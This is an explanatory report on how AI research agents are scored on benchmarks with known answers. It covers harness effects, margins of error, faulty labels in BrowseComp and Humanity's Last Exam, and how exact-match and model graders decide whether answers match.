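# Evaluating AI research agents against known answers: accuracy, variation between runs, and what the scores can show

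## Research agents and the scoring of their answers

A research agent is a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, that plans, searches, reads sources and reasons over many steps before giving an answer. OpenAI and Google offer agents under the name Deep Research, and other groups have released open-source agents such as MiroThinker and Tongyi DeepResearch. Developers commonly test these agents on questions with known answers and publish the percentage each agent gets right. Claims that one agent is better than another are usually based on that single percentage.

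### One attempt, from question to answer

The survey *Deep Research of Deep Research* (Yu, 2026) describes a research agent's basic cycle as a loop of thought, action and observation. The model only produces text. When that text contains a request for a tool, such as a web search, the surrounding software carries out the request, adds the result to the text so far, and calls the model again on the longer text. The loop repeats until it reaches a stopping condition, usually that the model has written a final answer.

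*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 900 questions for research agents. One task is to list every country with between 1 and 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 years and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%, using World Bank data for 2023 and leaving out countries with no immunization figure for that year. An agent might begin by writing a short plan and a search query for the population table. A search tool returns a list of links, the model picks one, and a second tool fetches the page. The model notes which countries fall in the population range, repeats the process for life expectancy and immunization, and strikes out the countries that fail either condition. Its answer is the few remaining names, separated by commas. An early mistake, such as using a population table for the wrong year, carries through to the final answer.

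In practice, agents also fail in more mundane ways. Another question in the same set is about the punctuality rankings of major US airports. GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model, found a spreadsheet that supposedly held all the data, reported that it could not open Excel files, and stopped. Google's agent found the same data, then searched other sources and got part of the answer.

### The model and its harness

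Whether an agent can open a spreadsheet depends partly on its harness, not just on the model's knowledge and reasoning. The harness is the software that provides the prompts and tools, limits the number of steps, handles text that grows too long, and sets the rules for retrying after a failure.

*Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes each part of its harness. The harness builds on an open-source framework with tools for running code, interpreting images and handing subtasks to sub-agents. It adds a search tool that returns the top ten Google results for each query and another tool that fetches the text of a page. A long search can take hundreds of tool calls and reach the limit on how much text a model can handle at once, so when the history passes a set length, the harness has the model summarise it and continue from the summary. The harness in *Marco DeepResearch* (Zhu, Jia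 and colleagues, 2026) instead discards the history when a search stalls and starts afresh with only the question and the standing instructions, within a total budget of up to 600 tool calls. It also has the agent check each candidate answer as it appears and weigh all the candidates together at the end.

An attempt is one try by an agent at one question. Its trajectory is the full record of the attempt, including the reasoning, tool calls, tool results and answer. In Zhu and colleagues' harness, an attempt may contain several fresh starts and several candidate answers, but it still counts as one attempt. A run is one pass through the set of questions, with one attempt at each.

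The same model can score differently depending on its set-up. According to figures that R&D World (2026) compiled in June, on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as a team of agents. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many disciplines, it scored 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with them.

Even a setting within one product can affect results, and a higher effort setting does not always raise the score. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that on a programming test, moving Claude Fable 5.2 from its "High" effort setting to "Max" raised the average cost of a task from $6.72 to $44.70, but the model scored lower at Max than at "Xhigh", the cheaper setting in between.

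Sometimes the harness changes which model answers. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, explains that Anthropic's safety filters screened every prompt to Claude Fable 5. When the filters flagged a prompt in Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it. One of those apps, Claude Code, recorded the switch in a separate log and not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model had done which task. A score therefore applies to a model in a particular harness at particular settings, and reporting only that "model X scored 88%" leaves out much of what produced the number.

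### Why teams want labelled answers

Each question has a recorded answer, called its label, which scoring treats as correct. Gupta and colleagues explain that many benchmarks rely on short labels because they make grading cheap, objective and easy to automate, whereas judging long written answers takes either expensive human checking or complicated model-based judges. The grader for short answers is often a language model too, but it only has to decide whether the agent's answer and the label mean the same thing. Zhu and colleagues point out that in this kind of search, checking a proposed answer is comparatively reliable, even though finding the answer is hard.

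Labels also make a test repeatable, as long as the right answer does not change. Gupta and colleagues therefore tie their questions to a date or a fixed source, such as a particular census.

A judge, human or machine, marks long reports either by comparing two and picking the better one or by checking each against a rubric, a written list of requirements. The two methods can disagree. AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, uses both. Franzen reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than Fable 5.2 in head-to-head comparisons, 1,800 points to 1,785, although Fable met the written requirements more often. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, makes the same distinction when he notes that Opus keeps an edge on a few tests where a judge evaluates the finished work.

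Labels do not settle all such disputes, though, because the scoring rule can still change which agent ranks higher. Many DeepSearchQA questions have a list as their answer. The strict rule counts a response as fully correct only if it contains every item on the recorded list and nothing else, and by that rule GPT-5 (59.4%) beats Gemini 3 Pro (56.6%). The benchmark's main ranking uses the same labels but gives partial credit, combining the share of the agent's items that are correct with the share of the correct items that the agent listed. By that measure, Gemini 3 Pro leads GPT-5, 76.9 to 73.2.

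### The main benchmarks

Yu describes a benchmark as one or more datasets together with the metrics and procedures used to assess and rank agents. Six benchmarks with labelled answers come up repeatedly in work on research agents.

GAIA, the oldest of these benchmarks, sorts its questions by how much work they take. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, count 53 public questions at Level 1 (at most five steps and one tool), 86 at Level 2 (five to ten steps and several tools) and 26 at Level 3 (no limit on steps or tools). In their tests on Level 3, GPT-4o with web search scored 6.6% and GPT-5 scored 44.2%.

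Scores have risen most on Humanity's Last Exam. Phan and colleagues (2025) reported a best score of 8% when they introduced the exam, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with tools.

| Benchmark | Questions | Kind of answer | Earlier score | 2026 score | Source of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (2023) | 165 public, at three levels | A number or a few words | 75.0% (GPT-5.2, late 2025)* | 93.1% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, October)* | Pang and colleagues |
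| FRAMES (2024) | 824 | A short answer combining several documents | About 41% (early baseline) | – | Mustahsan and colleagues |
| BrowseComp (2025) | 1,266 | One short answer that is hard to find | 59.2% (Gemini 3 Pro, late 2025) | 93.3% (Claude Mythos 5, team of agents, June) | Pang and colleagues; R&D World |
| xbench-DeepSearch (2025) | About 100 | A short answer, in Chinese | 71.6% (Gemini 3 Pro, late 2025) | 72.0% (GLM-5.2, October) | Pang and colleagues |
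| Humanity's Last Exam (2025) | 2,500 | A short answer or multiple choice | 8% (January 2025) | 74.2% (Claude Fable 5.2 with tools, November) | Phan and colleagues; Anthropic |
| DeepSearchQA (2026) | 900 | One answer or a complete list | 44.2% (o3 Deep Research, a 2025 system) | 66.1% (Gemini Deep Research, January) | Gupta and colleagues |

*On the 103 GAIA questions that need only text.

FRAMES has no 2026 entry because Pang and colleagues leave it out of their comparison. The other rows show the general direction fairly well but the exact gains poorly, since the two scores in a row often come from different harnesses. For example, Pang and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on GAIA themselves but copied the GPT-5.2 score from an earlier report with its own settings. Small sets need extra care because each answer has a larger effect on the score. xbench-DeepSearch has about 100 questions,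 so one more right answer adds about a percentage point, which is more than the difference between its two entries.

### Accuracy and its margin of error

Accuracy, also written as pass@1, is the share of questions an agent is expected to answer correctly with one attempt at each. The number of attempts matters. When Gupta and colleagues drew eight samples per question from Google's agent instead of one, the share of fully correct responses rose from 67.2% to 85.7%.

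A published score is an estimate of accuracy. Suppose an agent answers 30 of 50 questions correctly, a score of 60%. If each right answer counts as 1 and each wrong one as 0, the average is 0.6. Right answers are then 0.4 above the average and wrong ones 0.6 below it. The standard deviation, here about 0.49, is the typical size of these gaps and describes how much results differ from one question to the next.

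The standard error describes how far the whole score is likely to be off. If the team wrote more batches of 50 similar questions and tested the agent on each, the agent might score 60% on one, 66% on the next and 54% on a third. The standard error is the typical distance between such a score and the agent's accuracy over an endless supply of similar questions. For 30 right answers out of 50, it is about 7 percentage points.

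A 95% interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the score, in this example from roughly 46% to 74%. The 95% means that if the team repeated the whole study many times and built an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. With only fifty questions, an agent with a true accuracy of 50% could easily have scored 60%, and so could one with a true accuracy of 70%.

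Adding questions narrows the interval, but slowly. DeepSearchQA has 18 times as many questions as the example, and the interval around its top score of 66.1% still extends 3.2 points on each side, about a quarter of the width in the example. The runner-up scored 65.2%, and Gupta and colleagues rightly call the two results statistically comparable.

Repeated attempts at the same questions are no substitute for new questions. Mustahsan and colleagues gave agents 64 attempts at each of 50 FRAMES questions, or 3,200 attempts in all. The simplest formula in their paper treats every attempt as independent evidence, which would put the standard error below one percentage point for an agent that scores 60%. That is far too small as a guide to how the agent would do on other questions, because it has tried only 50. If it always answers the same 30 correctly and fails the other 20, the later attempts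 add almost no information. The paper also separates the variation between questions from the variation between attempts, which is the better way to treat such data.

The standard error covers chance and the draw of questions. It leaves out a wrong label or an unfair comparison, and no number of extra questions would cure either. Between the writing of a question and the claim that one agent beats another, error can enter at six steps:

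- The label. The recorded answer may be wrong, or the question may have more than one right answer.
- The grader. It may reject a correct answer because of its wording, or accept an incorrect one.
- The sources available. A page that the answer depends on may have changed or disappeared, a tool may time out, or the agent may come across a copy of the benchmark with its answers.
- Chance. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same agent can search differently on a second attempt and reach a different answer.
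- The choice of questions. In the harness of Pang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro beat GLM-5.2 on GAIA by 93.1% to 79.6% and lost to it on xbench-DeepSearch by 68.0% to 72.0%.
- The choice of baseline, the system against which a team measures a new agent's gain. In one programming comparison that Franzen describes, Fable 5.2 ran at its Xhigh effort setting and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at Medium.

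## How questions with known answers are written, and how often the answers are wrong

A question for a research agent should be hard to answer, but its writer must already know the answer. Benchmark makers write such questions in several ways, each of which can introduce different mistakes.

### Working backwards from a fact

BrowseComp's question writers started with an obscure fact as the answer, collected details about it, and turned them into clues that are hard to search for but easy to confirm.

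In an invented example, a question writer finds the obituary of a botanist, Ilse Marn. She was born in a port town in the 1920s, taught at a school before her doctorate, described a new moss from a volcanic island, and had a brother who rowed at the Olympics. The writer lists these details and asks for the botanist's name. Anyone with the obituary can check the answer in a minute, but an agent without it has no name to search for, and each clue on its own fits many people.

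The writer also has to be sure that nobody else fits the clues. Suppose there have been 20,000 other botanists. Say 10% were born in the 1920s, 20% came from port towns, 10% taught at a school first and 5% described a moss from a volcanic island. Multiplying 20,000 by these shares gives about two people who fit all four clues. If one botanist in 200 had a brother who rowed at the Olympics, adding that clue lowers the expected number to 0.01, and the question seems to have only one answer.

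But the multiplication is valid only if the clues are unrelated. If Icelanders described most of these mosses, and most Icelandic towns are ports, the port-town clue rules out few of the botanists. People may also disagree about which islands count as volcanic. To prove that Marn is the only match, the writer would have to check all 20,000 botanists, including those whose brothers no web page mentions. In practice, writers search for a second match for a while and stop when they find none. An agent that makes hundreds of searches may find a match the writer missed and be marked wrong.

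Adding clues to a question makes it less likely that another answer also fits, but each added clue could be wrong. *FINEVERIFY* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used two models to split benchmark questions into separate conditions. Questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a checked subset of BrowseComp, had about 13 conditions each, while those from DeepSearchQA, xbench-DeepSearch and GAIA had three or four. If every condition had a 1% chance of being false, about 12% of questions with 13 conditions would contain a false one, compared with 3% of questions with three.

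### Experts, reviewers and automatic pipelines

Expert annotators wrote the questions for DeepSearchQA. Gupta and colleagues report that three other people then researched each question without seeing the annotator's answer (the label). The team compared the reviewers' answers with the label. Where they differed, the team decided whether the label needed changing, the reviewer had made a mistake, or the question was ambiguous, and it dropped the ambiguous questions. Hiding the label matters because a reviewer who knows the expected answer can easily stop at the first page that supports it. The check is weaker when the annotator and the reviewers all rely on the same faulty source, because they will then agree on the same wrong answer.

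A third approach is to have people do the whole research task themselves. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the company FutureSearch, has 89 task instances in 8 categories, with answers that skilled people worked out. These tasks can be closer to ordinary research, because the questions don't have to be built around a convenient fact. But the reference answers are only as good as the research behind them, and an agent that did the research better would get no credit for it. The work is also slow, which keeps such sets small.

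Pang and colleagues automated the backwards method to produce questions for training their agents. One model searches for a little-known target that reliable sources describe, and another writes the core clues. Each clue has a candidate set, meaning all the things that fit it. Writing *t* for the target and *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on for the candidate sets, the pipeline requires that:

- every set contains *t* and has at least a minimum number of members, so that no single clue gives the answer away;
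- the sets have only *t* in common, or in symbols *C*₁ ∩ *C*₂ ∩ … = {*t*}.

The pipeline then hides the names in the clues. If a clue names a museum, for example, a model replaces the name with further clues that describe the museum, and may replace the names in those clues too. The result is a tree of clues with the target at its root, including some deliberately broad clues that suggest false leads.

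After a model turns the tree into a question, the pipeline runs two checks. In one, a model looks for a different target that also fits, and if it finds one, the question goes back for repair. In the other, a strong model tries to solve the question from scratch, and the pipeline accepts the question only if the model reaches the recorded answer with clear support from sources. Pang and colleagues say these checks give high confidence that the question has a single answer, which is fair. The checks don't prove it, because a model has to list the candidates for each clue, and the pipeline will miss any rival that isn't on those lists.

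The solving check removes most wrong labels, because a wrong label passes only if the strong model makes the same mistake. It also removes sound questions that are too hard for that model. Losing them is a reasonable trade-off for training data, but a serious drawback for a test of the best agents.

### How a label can be faulty

Some labels or clues are based on a wrong fact. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a BrowseComp question about a book whose author supposedly later returned to acting, but the author and the actor were two people with the same name. Another question, which Zhao and colleagues examined, asks for a mosque with more than 400,000 square feet of interior space, near a hospital founded after 1930. Wikipedia lists the intended mosque at about 248,000 square feet, and the hospital existed before 1927.

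Other questions have several valid answers. One asks for a book about an addictive substance made from a flower. Its author must be someone whose collection a library bought with money from two donors with the same surname. Barbara Hodgson wrote two books that fit, but the label listed only one. Sometimes the valid answers are different names for the same person or thing. The label for a question about a Nigerian pastor was "Eno Ebele Jerry", but she also appears in print as Eno Ebele Eze. An agent that gives the other name may be marked wrong, depending on the grader.

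A recorded answer can also go out of date. Fixing the year in the question, as Gupta and colleagues do, prevents most such errors, but the source still has to make that year's figures easy to find. One of Gupta and colleagues' questions depends on how many mammography machines OECD countries had in 2023. When Zhao and colleagues opened the OECD page in April 2026, it showed figures for 2022 until the reader changed the year by hand. Zhao and colleagues' software could not do this, so it failed to confirm a correct answer.

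### Audits of BrowseComp

Chen and colleagues checked BrowseComp to attach supporting documents to every question. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each of the 1,266 questions and its answer, and asked for web pages that supported each clue. The model failed to provide evidence for 124 questions, and another 137 depended on at least one page that the team could not download. For the remaining 1,005, 14 student annotators marked the passages that supported each clue and judged whether the clues together led to the answer. When the evidence was insufficient, they searched for at least another 20 minutes before giving up. The work took more than 400 hours, or about 24 minutes per question.

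The annotators approved 830 questions. About a third of BrowseComp was excluded, mostly because evidence was missing rather than because the answers were wrong. The team also removed 42 questions because they required distances from Google Maps, which a fixed set of documents cannot supply. It removed 13 more because the expected answer was ambiguous or not unique. In one of these, three usernames were credited with the same story, and the expected answer was only one of them.

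The 13 are probably an undercount, because an annotator who looks for support for a known answer has little reason to look for a second one. Zhao and colleagues later found more such cases among the approved questions. They took a random sample of 200 and used a model to check proposed answers against each condition. They flagged a question if the model gave the recorded answer but could not confirm some condition, or if several different answers passed every check. Two authors inspected each flagged case independently, and they counted a fault only when both agreed.

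Ten questions, or 5% of the sample, had confirmed faults. Considering sampling error alone, the rate among all the questions could be roughly 2% to 8%. Four of the ten had a false clue. The other six had more than one valid answer, though in three of those the answers were only variants of one name.

The true rate may well be higher, because the inspection covered only flagged cases. Neither search was well suited to finding the most damaging fault, a wrong recorded answer. The first search does not apply if the model never gives that answer, and the second finds no conflict if only the true answer passes every check. Yet few of the ten faults found would make a good agent lose a point. The model gave the recorded answer despite each false clue, and a sensible grader would accept the name variants. That leaves three questions out of 200 where an agent could give a different, valid answer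 and clearly lose the point.

### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Faults are much more common in Humanity's Last Exam. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, described its questions as having unambiguous, easily verified solutions, but the way they collected the questions made this hard to guarantee. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the makers offered $500,000 in prizes for questions that leading models could not answer, and received more than 70,000 submissions. The models failed to answer about 13,000 of these correctly, and those went to human reviewers with graduate degrees. The final public set has 2,500 questions.

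A question with a wrong label passes the first filter almost automatically, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. If 5% of the 70,000 submissions had wrong labels and all of those passed, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers, or 27%. The reviewers would have had to catch most of them to bring the rate back down to 5%.

The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam seem to have missed many wrong answers. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific literature, used human experts and AI analysis to check the exam's biology and chemistry questions. It found that about 29% had answers that published research contradicts or shows to be misleading (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). According to the article, the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and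 did not have to check its accuracy in full. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

Scale AI, which made the exam with the Center for AI Safety, then ran its own check in these fields and put the rate at 18%. The rate rose to 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to count a question as disputed. Part of the gap between the two audits therefore comes from how each one counted faults, and experts do disagree on questions this difficult. Neither rate should be applied to the whole exam, which also covers mathematics and the humanities.

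*HLE-Verified* (2026) covers all subjects. It verified 668 of the 2,500 questions as correct, repaired another 1,143, and did neither for the remaining 689. Two experts worked on each repair independently, a model checked the results for consistency, and experts made the final decision. Eight leading models scored an average of 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer was wrong.

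These two gains roughly indicate how many faults affected the scores. If scores had risen by 30 to 40 points across all 1,143 repaired questions, which make up 63% of the revised set, the overall gain would have been 19 to 25 points. The actual gain of 7 to 10 points suggests that seriously faulty questions made up between 18% and 33% of the set, assuming that they account for the whole improvement. Many of the other repairs must have made little difference to whether a model got the question right.

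The exam's makers have also revised it. Scale Labs reports that HLE-Rolling, a version that the Center for AI Safety keeps updating, incorporates a year of corrections from internal checks and outside experts. Its September 2026 release also replaces some easy questions with harder ones, so the difference between a model's scores on the original and on this version reflects both the corrections and the harder questions. Another refined version, HLE-Diamond, has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives it a 10% weight in the firm's overall index of model ability. The firm runs it without tools, so these scores describe models, not research agents.

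### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose a share *e* of the labels is wrong and a correct agent always loses the point on those questions. A perfect agent then scores 1 − *e*. An agent with accuracy *a* on the correctly labeled questions scores (1 − *e*) × *a*, and the gap between any two agents shrinks by the same factor. With 5% wrong labels, the highest possible score is 95%, and a true gap of 20 points is measured as 19 points.

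That small loss matters far more near the top of the scale, as these figures for *e* = 5% show:

| Published score | Accuracy on sound questions | Questions missed per 100 | Misses caused by labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 31.6% | 70 | 5 (7% of misses) |
| 60% | 63.2% | 40 | 5 (13% of misses) |
| 93% | 97.9% | 7 | 5 (71% of misses) |

Suppose five of every 100 questions are faulty and agents are marked wrong on all five. If an agent scores 30%, nearly all its misses are its own failures, and better labels would make little difference. At 93%, about the best current BrowseComp score, most of the misses would come from faulty questions. Faulty questions also make comparisons misleading. Agents that score 91% and 93% miss nine and seven questions per 100, which looks like a modest difference. Without the five faulty questions, they miss four and two, so one makes twice as many real mistakes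 as the other.

Humanity's Last Exam may already be close to this point. If the 18% error rate from Scale AI's check held for the whole exam, the ceiling would be 82%, and Claude Fable 5.2's score of 74.2% would be equivalent to about 90% on the sound questions. Scale Labs presumably means this limit when it describes HLE-Rolling as somewhere for researchers to move once models reach the original exam's "noise ceiling".

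Agents sometimes match a faulty label. Let *m* be the chance that they do. The score is then (1 − *e*) × *a* + *e* × *m*. For the four BrowseComp-Plus questions with false clues, *m* is high, because the recorded answer can still be found. When a question has two equally prominent valid answers, *m* may be about one half. The ceiling is therefore often higher than 1 − *e*, and a calculation that uses only an audit's fault rate can overstate how much faulty labels lower the score.

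Differences in *m*, the share of wrong labels an agent matches, can also rank the less accurate agent first. For example, one agent might get 96% of the correctly labeled questions right and match none of the wrong labels. Another might get 94% right but match 60% of the wrong labels, perhaps because it relies on the same inaccurate web page as the question writer. If 5% of the labels are wrong, the first agent scores 91.2% and the second 92.3%.

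### Correcting labels after seeing the models' answers

The easiest way to find faulty labels is to check the questions where a strong model's answer differs from the label. Corrections found this way can raise that model's score but almost never lower it. The model gains a point when its answer was right and the label was wrong, but if both were wrong in the same way, nobody checks the question and the model keeps a point it should lose. An equally accurate agent whose answers were not used to choose the questions gains points only on the corrected questions that it also happened to answer correctly.

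Zhao and colleagues were open to this objection because they used their own method to find the ten faults, corrected them, and then reported results on the corrected set. To address it, they repeated the experiment on 150 other BrowseComp-Plus questions, which they left uncorrected. Their method raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 49.5% to 60.5% on the corrected set, a gain of 11 points, and from 53.3% to 64.0% on the uncorrected set, a gain of 10.7 points. The corrections clearly do not explain the improvement over a single attempt. It is less certain that the method is better than its rivals, because it beat the best of them by only two questions out of 200 on the corrected set and one out of 150 on the uncorrected set. Scoring the same 200 questions before and after correction would have tested the objection more directly.

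The score gains in *HLE-Verified* are open to a similar doubt. Scores should rise when experts correct wrong answers, but they would also rise if the experts had favoured the answers models tend to give. Having two experts work independently and others make the final decision reduces that risk, but some remains because the consistency check used a model.

The way questions are selected can also bias scores downward. Humanity's Last Exam kept questions because particular models failed them, which lowered those models' first scores. It later removed questions that a model answered correctly only with search and whose answers were easy to find on the web. That makes sense for an exam of expert knowledge, but it leaves a research agent less to gain from searching.

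Auditors can avoid most of these problems by choosing questions at random, including ones where the models agree with the label, and having experts answer them before seeing the label or any model's answer. DeepSearchQA's reviewers worked without seeing the label. This method takes much more work than checking only disagreements. Chen and colleagues' annotators had the answers in front of them, and at their pace one pass through all 1,266 BrowseComp questions would take about 500 hours.

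## How a grader decides whether an answer matches

Even when the label is correct, the team running a test has to decide whether the agent's answer means the same thing as the label. Most teams use a text-matching program, a language model or both for this. The choice of grader and the rules for unclear cases can change a score by several points even when the agent stays the same.

### Exact match

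The simplest grader is a program that checks whether the answer and the label are the same text. Since "3,000" and "3000" would otherwise count as different, the program first normalises both texts, which means rewriting them in a standard form. Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Puzzling-Bench*, describe the steps they used to grade answers to puzzles:

- change everything to lower case and remove quotation marks, formatting and openings such as "the answer is";
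- turn number words into digits and drop thousands separators, so that "forty-two" becomes "42";
- replace hyphens with spaces and remove other punctuation;
- treat numbers of equal value as equal, so that 1/2 matches 0.5.

Exact match takes little compute, is repeatable, and rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects many correct ones. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, had people judge 141 short factual answers. Exact match accepted none of the 26 wrong answers but rejected 48 of the 115 correct ones (42%). A looser rule, which accepts any answer that contains the label, rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted two wrong ones.

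The losses are smaller when the agent writes its answer in a fixed, short form. In *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) told their agent to finish with only a short factual answer. On hard search questions from *SealQA* (2025), exact match accepted 65 of the agent's 76 correct answers. A person accepted the other 11, in which the answer and label differed in ways such as "Astra Zeneca" and "AstraZeneca", or "3" and "3 players".

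Depending on the model, only 45% to 60% of the answers that Sharma and colleagues finally accepted for their puzzles were exact matches. A ranking based on exact match therefore partly reflects how closely each model's phrasing happens to follow the labels.

### Language models as graders

A model grader reads the question, the label and the agent's response, and returns a verdict. *ToolAnchor* (2026) reproduces the grader instructions for BrowseComp. Under these instructions, the grader must explain whether the agent's final answer differs meaningfully from the label, without trying to solve the problem or arguing for a different answer. It therefore judges answers against the label even when the label is wrong.

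Sharma and colleagues combine exact match with model grading by sending the model only the answers that fail exact match. This can raise a score above that from exact match alone but never lower it. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study of questions about Indian financial regulation, therefore reports the combined scores separately from scores where the model's grade decides whether each answer is right or wrong. For short answers the difference should be small, since exact match accepts so few wrong ones.

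Different papers can use different graders for the same benchmark. GAIA originally used a near-exact text match. *DAGent* (2026) replaced it with a model grader, to be consistent with how the paper graded its other benchmarks. Two published GAIA scores may therefore differ partly because of the grading.

### Answers that are lists

For DeepSearchQA, a model grader checks whether each item on the recorded list appears in the response, and notes any extra items. Three measures follow from these counts:

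- Precision is the share of the agent's items that are correct.
- Recall is the share of the correct items that the agent listed.
- F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a question asks which countries border Switzerland. The label lists Austria, France, Germany, Italy and Liechtenstein. An agent answers "Austria, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, Slovenia", which has four correct items, two extra and one missing. Its precision is 4/6 (67%), its recall is 4/5 (80%) and its F1 is 73%. The table shows how the result changes if the agent corrects some or all of its mistakes.

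| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 | DeepSearchQA category | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four correct, two extra | 67% | 80% | 73% | Partially correct | 0 |
| Four correct, no extras | 100% | 80% | 89% | Partially correct | 0 |
| All five, two extra | 71% | 100% | 83% | Correct with extraneous answers | 0 |
| All five, no extras | 100% | 100% | 100% | Fully correct | 1 |

An answer with no correct items falls into a fourth category, fully incorrect, and scores zero on every measure. F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, which discourages long lists of guesses. An agent that named 50 countries, including all five correct ones, would have 100% recall but 10% precision, so its F1 would be only 18%.

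The benchmark's main score is the average F1 over all questions. The categories help explain why Gemini 3 Pro beats GPT-5 on F1 but loses under the strict rule. According to Gupta and colleagues, GPT-5 was fully incorrect on 19.9% of questions and Gemini on 12.8%. That leaves about 21% of GPT-5's responses and 31% of Gemini's between fully correct and fully incorrect. Both models averaged an F1 of about two thirds on those responses, so Gemini leads because it gets something right more often, not because its partial answers are more complete.

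### Rules for failures and unclear answers

Some attempts end without an answer because a tool fails or time runs out. Mustahsan and colleagues at the search company You.com allowed 120 seconds for each attempt at a GAIA question. They counted timeouts and unrecoverable errors as wrong answers, to reflect how agents perform in real use. Their score therefore measures what an agent can do in two minutes, and isn't comparable with a score from a harness that allows hundreds of tool calls.

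Sharma and colleagues left failed attempts out of their scores, and they warn that this makes slow models look better than they are. Kimi K3 failed to complete 26 of 255 puzzles and scored 60.7% on the rest, just ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, which completed all 255 and scored 60.0%. If the failures counted as wrong answers, Kimi K3 would score 54.5%. Claude Opus 4.8, with 23 failures, would drop from 62.9% to 57.3%, and GPT-5.6 Sol would move from fifth place to third.

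Which rule is better depends on the purpose of the test. Failing to finish within a reasonable time limit is a weakness in an agent, but an outage at the company that hosts the model is not. If a team publishes the number of failures of each kind, readers can work out the score under either rule.

Refusals raise a similar problem. Feng and colleagues' sample also contained 37 responses in which a model declined to commit to an answer. The models were right 82% of the time if these are excluded, and 65% if they are counted as wrong. *RENDER* (2026), a study of memory in language models, counts refusals as wrong. The drawback of this rule is that a wrong guess scores no worse than an honest "I don't know".

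Graders also differ on how to score an agent that offers several answers at once. Asked for the capital of Australia, an agent might reply "Canberra or Sydney". The F1 formula would give this 67%, but Gupta and colleagues give it zero because the question has only one answer. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) also tells its grader to reject such a reply. Mustahsan and colleagues ask their grader only whether the label is present in the response. A grader that follows this literally would accept "Canberra or Sydney", so agents that hedge will score higher under this rule.

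Rounding rules range from vague to precise. The BrowseComp-Plus instructions in *DAGent* allow "a small margin of error for numerical problems" and let the grader decide its size. In *Robust Hierarchical Structures for Agentic Document Analysis* (2026), the instructions for finance questions set tolerances, such as 0.005, according to the rounding the question requires. They also penalise a correct number in the wrong unit. In their audit, Selvam and Ghosh rejected rounded values, so an answer of 4.2 would presumably fail against a label of 4.17, but it could pass under the BrowseComp-Plus rule.

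An answer can be more or less specific than the label. *RENDER* accepts "Denver" for "Denver, CO" but rejects "John" for "John Smith". *ContextBudget* (2026) lets an answer add correct detail, although a grader that sees only the label may be unable to check it. Some cases have no obvious solution. Selvam and Ghosh treated "Punjabi" and "Western Punjabi" as different answers, but another careful reviewer might well have accepted the match.

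### How often model graders agree with people

On short single answers, model graders agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. For *SealQA*, two authors graded 100 answers and settled their differences, and the model grader matched their verdicts on 98. With only 100 answers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 93% to over 99%. *Why Don't You Know?* also reports 98% agreement on single-answer questions, based on one person's check of 50 answers from each model. In *SAGE* (2025), human annotators agreed with each other on 97% to 98% of 300 short answers in each setting. Even Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, reached human-level agreement in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025).

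Agreement with human graders is lower when answers are longer or only partly right. The grader in *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents' memory, matched human verdicts on 92.7% of 300 answers. In *Climate Finance Bench* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an annotator graded 330 answers as correct, incomplete or incorrect. They agreed on 84% when "incomplete" could count as a match and on 69% when it could not. *VeriWeb* (2025) compared model and human scores, from 0 to 10, for 50 responses from a deep research agent. The two scores were within two points of each other for 92% of responses, and the model was stricter on responses of middling quality.

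A grader can agree with people on most answers and still produce a score with a large error if most of its mistakes go the same way. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model grader agreed with people on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. It wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted only 0.9%. As a result, it scored GPT-4o at 62.1%, while people judged 72.0% of the answers correct. If the same number of mistakes had been split evenly between the two kinds, the two scores would have matched.

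What the people were asked to judge also matters. Feng and colleagues' annotators looked up the facts themselves and did not see the labels. On 384 answers, a model grader that relied on the labels accepted about 3% of the wrong answers but rejected about 20% of the correct ones. During development, the team had traced most such rejections to valid answers missing from the labels. A check in which people only compare answers with the labels would miss these errors.

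Some teams compare model graders with each other, which is weaker evidence because the graders can all be wrong about the same answers. Sharma and colleagues tried three graders from two model families. The graders agreed on 95% to 97% of verdicts, and the choice between them changed no model's score by more than 1.6 points.

### Correcting a score for grading errors

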